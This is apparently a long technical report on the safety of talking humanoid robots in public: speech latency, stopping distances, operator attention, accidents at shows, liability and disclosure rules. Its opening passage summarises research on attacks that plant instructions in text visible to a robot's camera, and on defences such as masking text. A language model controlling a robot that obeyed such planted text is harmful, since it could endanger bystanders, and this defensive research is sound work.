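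Defences against attacks that use text in the surroundings work well in tests but have side effects. In tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, adding an instruction to ignore such text cut the attack success rate from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having the model check each plan in a separate query reduced the rates to 4.1% and 2.9%. Covering all text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack on all three models tested, in 5,400 trials.

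A robot that cannot read also misses genuine warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that ignored a handwritten note about wet paint and picked up the toy. In another case, irrelevant words in an artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. Li and colleagues tried a compromise, a filter that blurs only text that looks like a hostile instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest remaining rate, giving a false all-clear in 23% of cases. For the trade-fair robot, the simplest solution is to leave the camera out of the dialogue channel, since the floor plan already shows where the coffee is.

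An output filter examines each reply before the speech synthesiser receives it. It can catch slurs, phone numbers and sentences from the hidden prompt, but it cannot distinguish a true "the path is clear" from a false one, because the words are the same. The developer can instead have the software replace any reply about stairs, exits, allergies or medical problems with a fixed sentence that sends the visitor to a member of staff. This will sometimes block a correct and useful answer, but the loss is small on a robot meant mainly for entertainment.

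The operator's mute button is for harmful speech that gets past the other defences. It works best as a switch in the loudspeaker's cable, because faulty or compromised software cannot override it there. Pressing it should also clear the conversation history, or the robot may resume the same kind of talk when the sound returns. Its main limitation is that the operator usually cannot press it quickly enough to stop a short sentence. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the robot says "the path is clear" in 1.6 seconds. The button can cut off a stream of insults, but after a single piece of dangerous advice, the operator has to call out a warning to the visitor.

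## How do delays in the conversation and in the remote control affect safety?

If a robot takes an extra second to stop, it may walk another metre or two, whereas the same delay in an answer usually only makes a visitor a little impatient. A developer therefore needs to calculate the time from a hazard appearing to the robot stopping separately from the time between a question and its answer.

### From a question to its answer

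Most robots use a *cascade*, in which separate programs recognise the speech, generate the reply and speak it. A *speech-to-speech model* takes in sound and produces sound without these stages.

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded sentences to three systems and timed how long a listener waited for the answer. Two of the systems were cascades with the same speech recogniser, language model and voice but different connecting software, Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. Without a tool call, the median wait was 1.8 seconds with Pipecat and 2.1 seconds with both LiveKit and GPT-Live. A tool call, for example to check a price, added about a second in every system.

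Part of the delay before a reply comes from detecting whether the speaker has finished. LiveKit's software usually took 0.58 seconds to do this, but in 31% of responses it predicted that the speaker would continue and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Speech recognition added almost nothing because it ran during the same pause. The language model then took about 0.7 seconds to begin its reply. Sending audio back and forth took about 0.19 seconds with Pipecat, which ran on the test computer, and 0.64 seconds with LiveKit, which used an internet server.

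Other developers report shorter waits. The cascade in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) produced its first sound after about 0.76 seconds, only slightly later than a speech-to-speech model in the same comparison, which took 0.70 seconds. The cascade in *Voice-Light* (2026) had a median wait of 0.76 seconds, measured until the sound left the server. It starts drafting a reply before confirming that the speaker has finished. In one set of turns, it could not use such a draft four times, and the median wait for those four turns was 1.5 seconds.

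The table adds up the delays at each stage, using low and high typical values from these three works and from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which sets a time budget for a medical voice system.

| Stage | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech, while recognition runs | 0.15–0.58 |
| First words from the language model | 0.28–0.78 |
| First sound from the synthesiser | 0.10–0.44 |
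| Network and other transmission | 0.19–0.64 |
| **Total** | **0.72–2.44** |

The total is rough because the stages come from different systems and can overlap, but it agrees with the measured waits. For example, *TASTE2* (2026) reports waits of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ChatGPT's phone app in March 2026. Some waits are much longer. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* reports that a language model on the developers' own server took 4.3 seconds to begin responding when it had to start up first, which could happen to the first visitor after a lunch break.

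Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared conversations in ten languages and found typical gaps of about 200 milliseconds between speakers. The robot takes roughly four to twelve times as long to reply. People manage the shorter gap by planning their reply while the other person is still talking.

A delayed reply can be dangerous if the visitor keeps walking. Someone who asks whether there are stairs ahead and walks on at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 3 metres in the two seconds before the reply begins, so a correct warning can come too late.

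Developers can easily underestimate how long a visitor waits for the loudspeaker to start if they rely on the software's own figures. Pipecat's reported delay was 9% shorter than the wait that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured, and LiveKit's was 22% shorter. OpenAI gives a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but listeners waited a median of 2.4 seconds across all responses, mostly because of the time the sound took to pass through OpenAI's service.

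### From a hazard to a standstill

When the operator sees a pushchair in the robot's path, she has to react and let go of the stick. The radio link has to carry the change, and the locomotion controller has to respond. During this time, *t*, the robot keeps walking at its speed *v*. It then brakes at a deceleration *a*, so the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

This example uses assumed delays of 0.6 seconds for the operator, 0.05 for the radio and 0.1 for the controller, so t = 0.75 seconds. It also uses an assumed deceleration of 1 metre per second every second. These figures are not measurements of any robot. In the last column of the table, the stop command has to pass through the dialogue channel, which is assumed to add 1.5 seconds.

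| Walking speed | Operator lets go of the stick | "Stop" passes through the dialogue channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.72 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 3.5 m | 6.5 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second nearly triples the stopping distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. At low speed, most of the distance comes from the delay. When an operator walks the robot slowly, reacting faster therefore shortens the distance more than better brakes would.

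The visitor may also be moving. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 1.75 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers another 2.45 metres, so the two have to be at least 3.7 metres apart when the operator notices the danger. If she notices it later, the visitor has to step aside.

The same formula converts the makers' safety distances into speed limits. AgiBot's *User Manual X2* advises people to stay at least 50 centimetres away from the humanoid's working area. If this is the only free space ahead of the robot, the robot must not walk faster than 0.5 metres per second. For Unitree's robot dogs, InDro Robotics' *Safety Instructions* calls for at least 3 metres from crowds and obstacles. That distance would be enough at speeds up to about 1.8 metres per second, but it is too far for a conversation in a noisy hall. The operator of a talking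 robot can instead wait for people to step back before walking it, or walk it very slowly.

A software speed limit helps because it works even if the operator pushes the stick too far. The AgiBot X2 starts in a mode that limits its forward speed to 0.8 metres per second, which gives a stopping distance of about 0.9 metres under the same assumptions. Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* lists speeds of up to 3 metres per second for the G1's running mode, which would give a stopping distance of 6.75 metres.

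The assumed deceleration is uncertain, because a biped may have to finish a step before it can slow down. If the robot brakes half as hard, its total stopping distance at 1 metre per second rises from 1.25 to 1.75 metres. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for the company's four-legged RBQ robot, gives a safety-stop distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors. That figure probably excludes the distance the robot covers while the operator reacts. Owners can measure their own robot's total stopping distance with a strip of tape on the floor and someone who calls for a stop at random moments.

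Safety also depends on how the operator stops the robot. On a G1 in standing mode, letting go of the stick makes the robot stop stepping and stand, according to Unitree. The emergency combination is slower because it takes two buttons, and it may be worse for anyone standing close because the robot sinks to the ground. Unitree also notes that some button combinations work only after two seconds when the robot is standing. An owner should find out before an event whether the emergency combination is one of them.

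### Why a shouted "stop" should not need the language model

A visitor in the robot's path may notice the danger before the operator does, and she will probably shout. If she reacts as quickly as the operator would have, but the dialogue channel adds 1.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second walks 1.5 metres further, which is more than the whole stopping distance with the stick.

The extra delay may be longer than 1.5 seconds. The robot doesn't have to speak before it stops, but the language model has to make a tool call. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice systems on spoken requests that required tool calls. The fastest, Gemini Live 3.1, made its call after 2.21 seconds. At 1 metre per second, that delay would bring the stopping distance to about 3.5 metres. A one-word command is simpler than the requests in that test, so a robot might respond to it sooner.

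Another system in the test, Ultravox, usually said something like "Let me check on that" before it called a tool. It began speaking after 3.9 seconds and called the tool after 6.0. A robot that did this could announce that it was stopping and then keep walking for two seconds.

The shout may also never reach the model. Khan and colleagues' software ignores the microphone while the robot speaks, so it would miss a "stop" shouted in the middle of the robot's sentence. Speech recognition can also fail, and a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that the important words are right. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' experiment, the two cascades got about 5% to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of the sums of money, even though the speaker had recorded the sentences with a headset and in much less noise than at a trade fair.

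Software can respond faster if it doesn't try to understand the words. Pipecat fell silent a median of 0.34 seconds after the recorded speaker interrupted it, because it reacted to any speech. But it also fell silent at 26 of 28 murmurs such as "uh-huh", which only meant that the speaker was listening. A robot that stopped walking whenever it heard a voice would avoid this kind of delay, but it would stop so often that it would make little progress.

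A reasonable compromise is a small program that recognises only the word "stop" and bypasses the language model. It will still miss some shouts, so it can only supplement the operator's stick and the stop button. Those controls need their own route to the motors that keeps working when the dialogue channel is slow, busy or switched off.

### When the controller's signal disappears

If the radio link fails while the stick is forward, letting go of it has no effect, and the robot has to stop by itself. With a link-loss timeout *T*, the distance from the loss of the signal to a standstill is

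d = vT + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.5 metres during a 0.5-second timeout before it starts braking, which brings its total stopping distance to 1 metre. At 2 metres per second, the total is 3 metres.

Several makers publish such times for velocity commands sent by software. In AgiBot's *Locomotion Control*, the X2's speed is set to zero if no new command arrives within 0.2 seconds, and the robot returns to a stable standing mode after 2 seconds. In Fourier's *Velocity Control*, a command stays valid for 1 second by default. The G1 also stops after 1 second, unless a developer switches on a continuous mode that keeps the latest command in force. Unitree recommends enabling that mode "with caution", and *Uni G1 Documentation* describes the robot as moving "indefinitely" in it. The distances below assume a speed of 1 metre per second and the same braking as before.

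| Robot and setting | How long a command lasts | Distance to a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 | 0.2 s | 0.7 m |
| Fourier humanoid, default | 1 s | 1.5 m |
| Unitree G1, default | 1 s | 1.5 m |
| Unitree G1, continuous mode | Until another command arrives | No limit |

These times do not necessarily apply to the hand controller, whose commands may reach the walking software by another route. MYBOTSHOP's manual lists a range of more than 100 metres in the open for the G1 controller, but not how long a walking robot takes to stop if the signal is lost. (Its "Remote Control Timeout" is an automatic shutdown after up to ten minutes without a connection.) An owner can test this by hanging the robot from its support frame, making it walk slowly in the air and switching off the controller. If the legs keep moving for several seconds, the robot should not walk near people.

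The remote control's signal may be weaker in a crowded hall than on open ground. Unitree's *GO1 User Manual*, for an older robot dog, warns that walls, doors and other obstructions can greatly weaken the signal. The controller's battery can also run out. According to MYBOTSHOP, the G1's controller lasts five hours and the robot about two, so an operator who changes only the robot's battery will lose the controller partway through the robot's third battery.

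A very short timeout also causes problems, because the robot will halt at every brief interruption. AgiBot recommends sending 50 commands a second, so the X2 stops only after about ten in a row are lost. Isolated losses will rarely stop it, but a group of visitors walking between the operator and the robot might block enough commands to do so. Frequent stops are annoying and may tempt the operator to lengthen the timeout.

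Delayed commands can defeat the timer. Some networks hold messages back when busy and deliver them together later. If the software restarts its timer whenever a message arrives, it treats a push on the stick from two seconds ago as new. The controller should therefore mark each command with the time it was sent, and the robot should discard any that are too old.

On a robot with an override, losing the operator's signal may give control to the language model. AgiBot's remote controller takes priority over most other programs on the X2, but once the controller's input has timed out, commands from those programs can take effect again. If a language model has been sending walking commands, the robot could start following them just when the operator can no longer intervene. This is an inference from the priority rules, not a reported incident. A developer can prevent it by making the robot stand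 still when it loses the controller's signal, until somebody resets it. Exclusion also avoids the problem, because the language model has no commands waiting to take effect.

### Steering from another city

An operator a few metres away sees the hall directly, but one who steers over the internet sees a delayed picture, and her commands take more time to reach the robot. If the picture takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second grows from 1.25 to 1.65 metres. If a bad connection raises the extra delay to 1.5 seconds, the stopping distance is 2.75 metres, the same as if the command had passed through the slow dialogue channel.

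Delay also makes turning less accurate. The X2 can turn at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. At that speed, with 0.4 seconds of extra delay, an operator who lets go when the picture shows the right direction will turn the robot about 23 degrees too far. If the robot then walks three metres, it will end up about 1.2 metres off course. The operator has to correct the error with the same delay, and may overshoot the other way.

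People adapt to such delays. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay*, Ferrell (1965) had people control a simple mechanical hand with delays of one to about three seconds. They learned to make a small movement and wait to see its result before making the next one. This is slow but works well if nothing else moves during the wait.

Children at a trade fair move during the wait. Walking in short bursts limits how far the robot can go on old information, but the operator still doesn't know what has happened since the last picture. She may also not see what is beside or behind the robot, and she cannot reach out to steady it. A robot steered from another city therefore needs its own obstacle detection or a second person beside it with a stop button. The stopping distance then depends on how quickly that person reacts, even if the internet connection is slow.

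### Speech that no longer fits the movement

Because the language model and the operator work independently, the robot can say one thing while the operator makes it do another. For example, a visitor might ask whether the robot will still be here in five minutes, and it might answer "I'll stay here" just as the operator pushes the control stick to make it walk. A father who hears this may let go of his daughter's hand right next to the robot. This can happen without any software failure, and the operator may not have heard the robot's answer.

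Delay makes such contradictions more likely. At 57 degrees per second, the robot makes a quarter turn in 1.6 seconds, less than the median wait in Popoca Moran and colleagues' tests. If the operator turns the robot while the language model is preparing an answer, "the exit is on my left" can send somebody the wrong way. An answer to one visitor may also reach another who has since stepped in front of the robot. For example, "Yes, you can eat that", meant for a visitor who asked about biscuits, could harm someone who has just asked about nuts.

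A long answer can go out of date even if it starts immediately. Thirty words take about 12 seconds to say, and a robot walking at half a metre per second covers 6 metres in that time. The visitor either misses the end of the answer or follows the robot to hear it, probably while looking at its face rather than the floor.

Interruptions create another mismatch between what the robot has said and what its software has recorded. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' calls, an "OK" cut off an offer after a few words. The record still contained the whole offer, including a question at the end, so the language model took the "OK" as agreement and closed the deal. On the trade-fair robot, a visitor's "uh-huh" could cut off "the coffee is past the pillar, but mind the steps" before the warning. The language model would have no reason to repeat the warning, because the conversation history would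 include it as already spoken. Software can avoid this by recording only the words the loudspeaker has played.

Preventing most other mismatches requires sending information from the movement controls to the speech software, which noninterference permits. When the operator moves the stick, the software can drop an unfinished answer or replace it with a fixed sentence such as "I'm moving now, please step back". It has to check the robot's position again just before the loudspeaker starts, because the position in the prompt may be two seconds old by then. Directions are safer if they refer to landmarks ("past the pillar") rather than to the robot's left or right. The character description can also include an instruction not to promise where the robot will go, although a language model may not always follow it.

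The controller cannot signal to the phone in the pouch that the robot is walking, but the phone's motion sensor can detect steps, so the phone could stop talking whenever the robot walks.

### How people react to slow answers

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters that answered after different delays. 57% preferred the characters that took 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. The delay also affected how much people trusted the characters and whether they wanted to continue. Most of the waits that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured were shorter than 6.5 seconds, but one in twenty lasted longer than about 4.6 seconds.

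In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated a language model's very quick answers as less thoughtful and useful than answers that came after a moderate delay, though they used the model in much the same way at every delay. This could be a safety problem, because if a robot pauses before wrongly saying the path is clear, people may think it has checked.

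The two experiments show that delay changes what people think of an answer. Neither used a physical robot or measured distances, collisions or other physical risk, so they don't show that delay makes people less safe. A visitor who hears no reply might lean towards the microphone, which would bring her within reach of the robot's arms and well inside its stopping distance. Researchers could test this by varying the delay and recording how close people come.

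Developers often fill the wait with a phrase such as "let me check". With GPT-Live's fillers, listeners heard a first sound about half a second earlier than with Pipecat, but the answer came no sooner. Popoca Moran and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality study in which spoken fillers and gestures made characters seem more responsive and natural. On a real robot, a gesture during the wait moves an arm when a visitor may be leaning in, so a short sound or a light is safer.

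## How dependable is the person with the controller?

An operator can stop a robot quickly only if she is looking at the right thing, and in public she has a lot to watch. She looks out for cables and kerbs near the robot's feet, children in the crowd and, outdoors, traffic. She has to keep track of the charge in both the robot's battery and the controller's. She also follows the conversation, so that she can mute an insult or turn the robot towards the person it is answering. Robots like Edward Warchocki depend on videos for their fame, so somebody has to film them, and in a small team that may also be the operator.

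Some operators add to this load, as Hong Rao did when he talked to reporters while steering Futurist.

### Steering while doing something else

There seem to be no experiments on people steering a humanoid through a crowd, so the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) had students follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick and press a button whenever a red light flashed. Students who were talking on the phone missed about twice as many red lights and reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. Listening to the radio or an audiobook had no such effect. An operator who half-listens to her robot is probably more like the radio listeners, while one who answers reporters is more like the students on the phone.

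An operator can also look in the right direction and still miss something. In *Gorillas in Our Midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked 192 people to count basketball passes in a video, and 46% of them failed to notice a person who walked through the game with an umbrella or in a gorilla suit. An operator concentrating on the robot's feet could miss a child in the same way. This may be less likely than in the experiment, because she expects children to be around and the viewers had no reason to expect the gorilla.

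In Chen and Joyner's (2009) *Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotics Operator's Tasks in a Multitasking Environment*, gunners in a simulated military vehicle found fewer targets when they also had to steer a ground robot, and even when they only had to monitor one. This suggests that the person who watches the crowd may miss more if given a second job.

Research on operators with a limited view is less relevant to someone standing beside the robot. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) observed rescue workers who steered robots by camera during a 16-hour disaster drill. The workers spent more time figuring out where the robot was and what surrounded it than steering it. An operator a few metres away can see these things directly, though she loses much of this advantage if she watches the robot through the phone she is filming with.

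An operator watching the robot directly can still miss someone in front of it. Suppose her eyes are 1.65 metres above the floor and she stands 3 metres behind a G1, which is 1.27 metres tall. Her line of sight over its head drops by about 13 centimetres per metre, so the robot can completely hide a one-metre-tall child standing up to 2 metres in front of it. Because the robot is narrow, she can see the child again by stepping to the side.

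Standing in front of the robot causes a different problem, because its left is then the operator's right. If the robot has turned by an angle θ from the direction she has in mind, and she walks it a distance *d*, it ends up

2d sin(θ/2)

from where she wanted it. With a quarter turn, one metre of walking puts it 1.4 metres from the intended spot. When the robot faces her, it goes exactly the wrong way, so an attempt to back it away from a child moves it towards the child. Practice helps, but an operator in a hurry may still fall back on her own left and right.

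*Mode confusion* is a mistake about which setting a machine is in. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, Sarter and Woods (1994) studied it with 20 airline pilots in a flight simulator and traced most of their difficulties to losing track of the active mode or misunderstanding how the modes worked. An operator standing beside a robot can still make this mistake, because a G1 in running mode can look just like a G1 in a slower mode, even though the same push on the stick produces a different speed. The sticks don't respond while Disney's character is dancing, so an operator could also think the controller is broken.

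### Accidents at shows

In November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a show at the science museum in Xiangyang, China. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The company that ran the show confirmed the robot was made by Unitree. A museum official described the operator as a full-time employee of a technology company who was still in training. The girl's family asked several times for his qualifications and training records but received nothing.

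A second kick drew worldwide attention. On 1 June 2026, a martial-arts robot at a park in Urumqi spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* described it as a G1 in a blue clown wig. Chinese state media said that the boy was not seriously hurt and that the park paused the performance, East Idaho News reported in *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026).

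Several reports, including *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (自由時報 (Liberty Times), 2026), said the park's manager was controlling the robot. This claim seems to come from the boy's parent, whom 林芷瑩 quotes in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任* on the Hong Kong site HK01. The parent was angry with the park but had no obvious reason to invent an operator.

Other robots hit or frightened people that spring. In Chengdu in February, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path at a shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator. In Shaanxi province on 21 March, a dancing robot came too close to the audience, spun round and struck a small child in the face with its arm, according to Lenta.ru's *Робот ударил ребенка в лицо и попал на видео* (2026). In Macau the same month, a woman looking at her phone on a narrow pavement was frightened when she turned round and saw a Unitree humanoid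 waiting behind her.

The robot that startled an elderly woman in Macau never touched her. Accounts of how it was controlled differ. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau* reports that the head of the education centre that owned it described a mixture of programmed instructions and remote supervision. Newsit.gr's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ στην Κίνα συνελήφθη από αστυνομικούς επειδή τρόμαξε γυναίκα* reports that a man of about 50 was operating it remotely to test it. These accounts can both be true if the man started a programmed walk and then watched the robot.

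Edward has fallen over at least twice. In March 2026, its dance with presenter Dorota Wellman on the breakfast programme *Dzień Dobry TVN* ended when it toppled onto a coffee table, as Super Express reported in *Dorota Wellman zatańczyła z nowym partnerem w "DDTVN". Reakcja Prokopa mówi wszystko*. The article does not identify who or what was controlling it. Robots In Life reports that a human operator was controlling it, but that site also invented a family kitchen for Edward. Photographers caught another fall backstage at a celebrity dance contest, according to Party.pl's *Nie do wiary, co Miszczak wyprawiał za kulisami "TzG"*, which gives no cause.

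| Incident | Injury | Who or what controlled the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025: kick | Four lost teeth, three stitches | An operator, who made a mistake, according to the museum |
| Urumqi, June 2026: kick | Not serious, according to state media | The park's manager, according to the boy's parent |
| Macau, March 2026: robot behind a pedestrian | None; a hospital checked the woman as a precaution | A person remotely, at least in part; accounts differ |
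| Chengdu, February 2026: collision | Bruising | A preset path; no explanation of why the robot left it |
| Shaanxi, March 2026: blow to the face | Not reported | Not reported |
| Edward, March 2026: fall onto a table | None reported | Not established |
| Edward, April 2026: fall backstage | None reported | Not reported |

Xiangyang is the only one of these cases in which an organisation responsible for the show has blamed the operator. The museum had a reason to blame him, though, because he worked for another company and a fault in the robot would have raised questions about the museum's choice of machine.

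Reports of such accidents often give a cause anyway. NDTV describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 and began kicking as it lay on the ground, supposedly because too many people had confused it. A robot running a stored martial-arts routine might also keep kicking after a fall, even if nothing had confused it. When a dancing robot got caught in a barrier at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, ABC News' *Dancing robot gets too funky at CES* (2026) reported only that it needed "some human guidance".

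None of these reports lists a language model as a cause. Most of the contact came from kicks, spins and dances, not from walking. An operator probably starts such a routine by pressing a button, and software then produces the movement. If so, "human-controlled" means only that a person chose when to start the routine, and she may be unable to stop the leg once it is moving. Her main safety decision is to check that nobody is within reach before she presses the button.

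We cannot tell from these cases how often operators make mistakes, because nobody has counted the shows that went well. The number of shows is also rising fast, so accidents could become more common even if each show became safer. Analysts cited by 中国新闻周刊 put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026.

### Training and a second pair of eyes

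Huang Nan, who helps run an amusement park with its own humanoids and robot dogs, told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business and that learning to use the remote control is very easy. That ease may be part of the problem, since a person can learn to make a robot kick in an afternoon without learning to judge a crowd.

His park has four regular operators and trains all its staff. At each show, a safety attendant works alongside the operator. The robots may not make large, fast movements while interacting with children, and staff must clear the area before a big move. These are sensible rules, but Huang said that the industry has no common standard and everything depends on each company's self-discipline. In Xiangyang, there was no barrier, cordon or attendant.

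A second person is most useful as a backup if she and the operator don't fail at the same time, but both are likely to look at the robot's face when it tells a good joke. It is better for this attendant to stand with her back to the robot and watch the audience, as stewards do at a football match. She also needs her own stop button, because shouting to the operator takes time.

A barrier works even when nobody is paying attention. It suits a kung-fu show better than a conversation, where the visitor has to be close enough for the microphones to pick up their voice. The owner can offer both by letting visitors approach only while the robot stands still and moving them behind the barrier before it dances.

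### One voice, one body, one character

Spectators can't see which part of a robot's behaviour comes from a person. One commenter on the video from Urumqi, quoted by NDTV, wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing". Another discussed who would be liable if nobody had been operating it. They may have been joking, but both treated the kick as the robot's decision. The park encouraged this by answering the criticism with a video in which the robot wore a note saying "I was wrong", although the park's manager had reportedly controlled the kick.

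Journalists write the same way. Super Express' *Kim jest Edward Warchocki?* says that Edward quarrelled with police because he wanted to enter Warsaw's Copernicus Science Centre without a ticket. If his owners were steering as usual, one of them walked the robot to the door, and the language model generated its side of the argument.

A good operator makes the robot seem more like a single character. *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* (2026) compared two robots on video. One talked about relevant objects and directed its gaze and gestures towards them, while the other used prepared speech and random gestures. Viewers rated the first as clearly more sociable. The operator of the trade-fair robot similarly matches its movement to the conversation by hand when she turns it towards the visitor who has just asked about coffee.

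That visitor may then assume that the robot also sees her foot, or the pushchair behind her. This is an inference, because the experiment measured people's impressions of videos, not where they stood. It is still worrying, because the language model may have no camera and the locomotion controller may not detect obstacles.

Children may need even less encouragement. In *Na spacerze z Edkiem*, the Polish legal columnist Jarosław Gwizdak (2026) describes children at a business congress who kept running up to a stand of robot dogs to ask if they could stroke them. He writes that a child sees a dog-shaped robot as more dog than robot.

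The closest field study took place at an innovation festival in Canberra. Herath, Busby Grant and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base, to ChatGPT and let visitors talk to it, as described in *First impressions of a humanoid social robot with natural language capabilities*. Eighty-eight people gave feedback. According to Inspenet's *Humanoid robot with ChatGPT put human social reaction to the test*, the study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran for ten days inside a transparent booth that kept out some of the noise.

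Visitors had mixed feelings. Their comments were about the robot's body and movements as well as its words, and they expected it to follow the usual rituals of conversation. This supports the idea that people judge speech and body together. But the study collected impressions without a comparison group, and talking to a robot in an enclosed booth is very different from meeting one that walks through a crowd. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a newer model would probably make the conversation smoother and the character more convincing.

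### Hidden operators in the laboratory

Researchers have long run *Wizard of Oz* studies, in which participants interact with a robot that seems to act by itself while a person secretly controls some or all of it. This lets researchers test a robot's behaviour before building the software for it. The method is common enough to have its own tools, such as *WoZ4U* (2021), an open-source control panel for the Pepper robot.

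In these studies, the operator usually supplies the words. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (2025), caregivers talked to Pepper over video calls while an experimenter out of view triggered its prepared questions from a laptop. In *Development Issues of Healthcare Robots* (2021), an operator controlled Pepper's speech, gestures and navigation when it talked to patients, typing some replies and choosing others from templates.

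The trade-fair robot reverses the usual division, because software talks and the hidden person moves the body. Wizard of Oz research is still informative because it shows how readily people accept the character in front of them. Nishio and colleagues, for example, found that people formed different impressions of several remote-controlled robots although the same person operated all of them, so the body shaped the impression more than the operator did.

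These studies provide much less evidence about safety. Pepper rolls on wheels, sessions are short and supervised, and a robot cannot kick a participant on a video call. Researchers also normally tell participants about the hidden operator afterwards, while visitors at a trade fair are not told.

### Who answers for words and who for steps

If speech and movement have separate causes, different people may be responsible when something goes wrong. The table is a practical starting point, not a statement of any country's law. More than one person can be to blame for the same accident.

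| What went wrong | Whom to ask first | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gave dangerous advice | The company that set up the dialogue channel | The conversation and the prompt |
| The robot walked into somebody while the stick was forward | The operator and her employer | Stick positions, video, training records |
| A stored dance or kick hit somebody | Whoever started it and whoever planned the audience's distance | Button presses, floor plan |
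| A gesture started by the language model hit somebody | The developer who connected the gesture | Tool calls, joint movements |
| The robot moved without any command | The manufacturer, or whoever changed its software | Motor commands, software versions |

European law also distinguishes the manufacturer from the operator, whom the Machinery Regulation treats as a driver. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It can also treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, which could affect someone who buys a G1 and gives it a new voice and movements.

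Proving who moved the robot may be the hardest part. The reports on Xiangyang and Urumqi rely on statements and videos, and a kick looks much the same on video whether a person or a program started it. If the robot recorded the time of every stick movement, button press and tool call, that record would settle most such disputes, provided the owner kept it where the operator couldn't edit it.

### What people have a right to know

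Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires disclosure about the voice. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

A walking robot is obviously a machine, but people may not realize that software chooses its words, because somebody could be speaking through a microphone. The owner of the trade-fair robot should therefore not rely on the exception. Article 50 also requires anyone who uses an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, and that duty may apply to the mood estimates in Khan and colleagues' software.

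China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 covering services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft required providers to make clear that users were talking to an AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours. Its definition might cover a character that remembers a child and asks about her day, but probably not directions to a coffee stand.

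Both sets of rules are about people who mistake software for a human. A visitor to a talking robot can make the opposite mistake and think software is steering it when a person is. Article 50 does not require the owner to correct this mistake, and neither did the Chinese draft.

Manufacturers also often don't say whether a person is steering. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covers ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no label, which doesn't mean that a person was steering. The site did not check the tenth, so its statement that none of the videos discloses when a person is steering applies to nine at most. Nobody else seems to have confirmed the count, and ten videos are too few to describe the industry.

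The strongest reason to identify the operator is that visitors need to know whom to shout at, since the robot cannot obey them when its language model has no control over walking. If they know that the woman in the yellow vest is steering, they can call to her instead. Parents can also judge better how close to let a child go once they know that the language model speaking to the child has no influence on where the robot walks.

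Performers can object that this spoils the show. People enjoy Edward because he seems to wander into a fast-food restaurant on his own, much as they enjoy a magic trick without asking how it works. Disney's operators and Cooperstein, who steers from within the crowd, rely on the same illusion. Constant reminders that someone is steering would ruin a joke, and a visible operator draws attention away from the character.

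But disclosure does not have to interrupt the interaction. In traditional Japanese puppet theatre, the puppeteers stand on the stage in full view, and audiences still follow the puppets. A sign at the edge of the area could say that an AI speaks and a person steers, and the operator could wear a vest, while the robot stays in character. Spoken disclosure can also be brief. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested the home robot NEO in 2025, a voice took about four seconds to say "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building".

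A more serious objection is that the sign could make people careless. Visitors who read that a person is steering may assume she is watching them, even while she is talking to a reporter or looking at her phone. Researchers could test this by putting up the sign on some days and not others and measuring how close people come to the robot. Until somebody does, the sign should also tell visitors how far away to stay.

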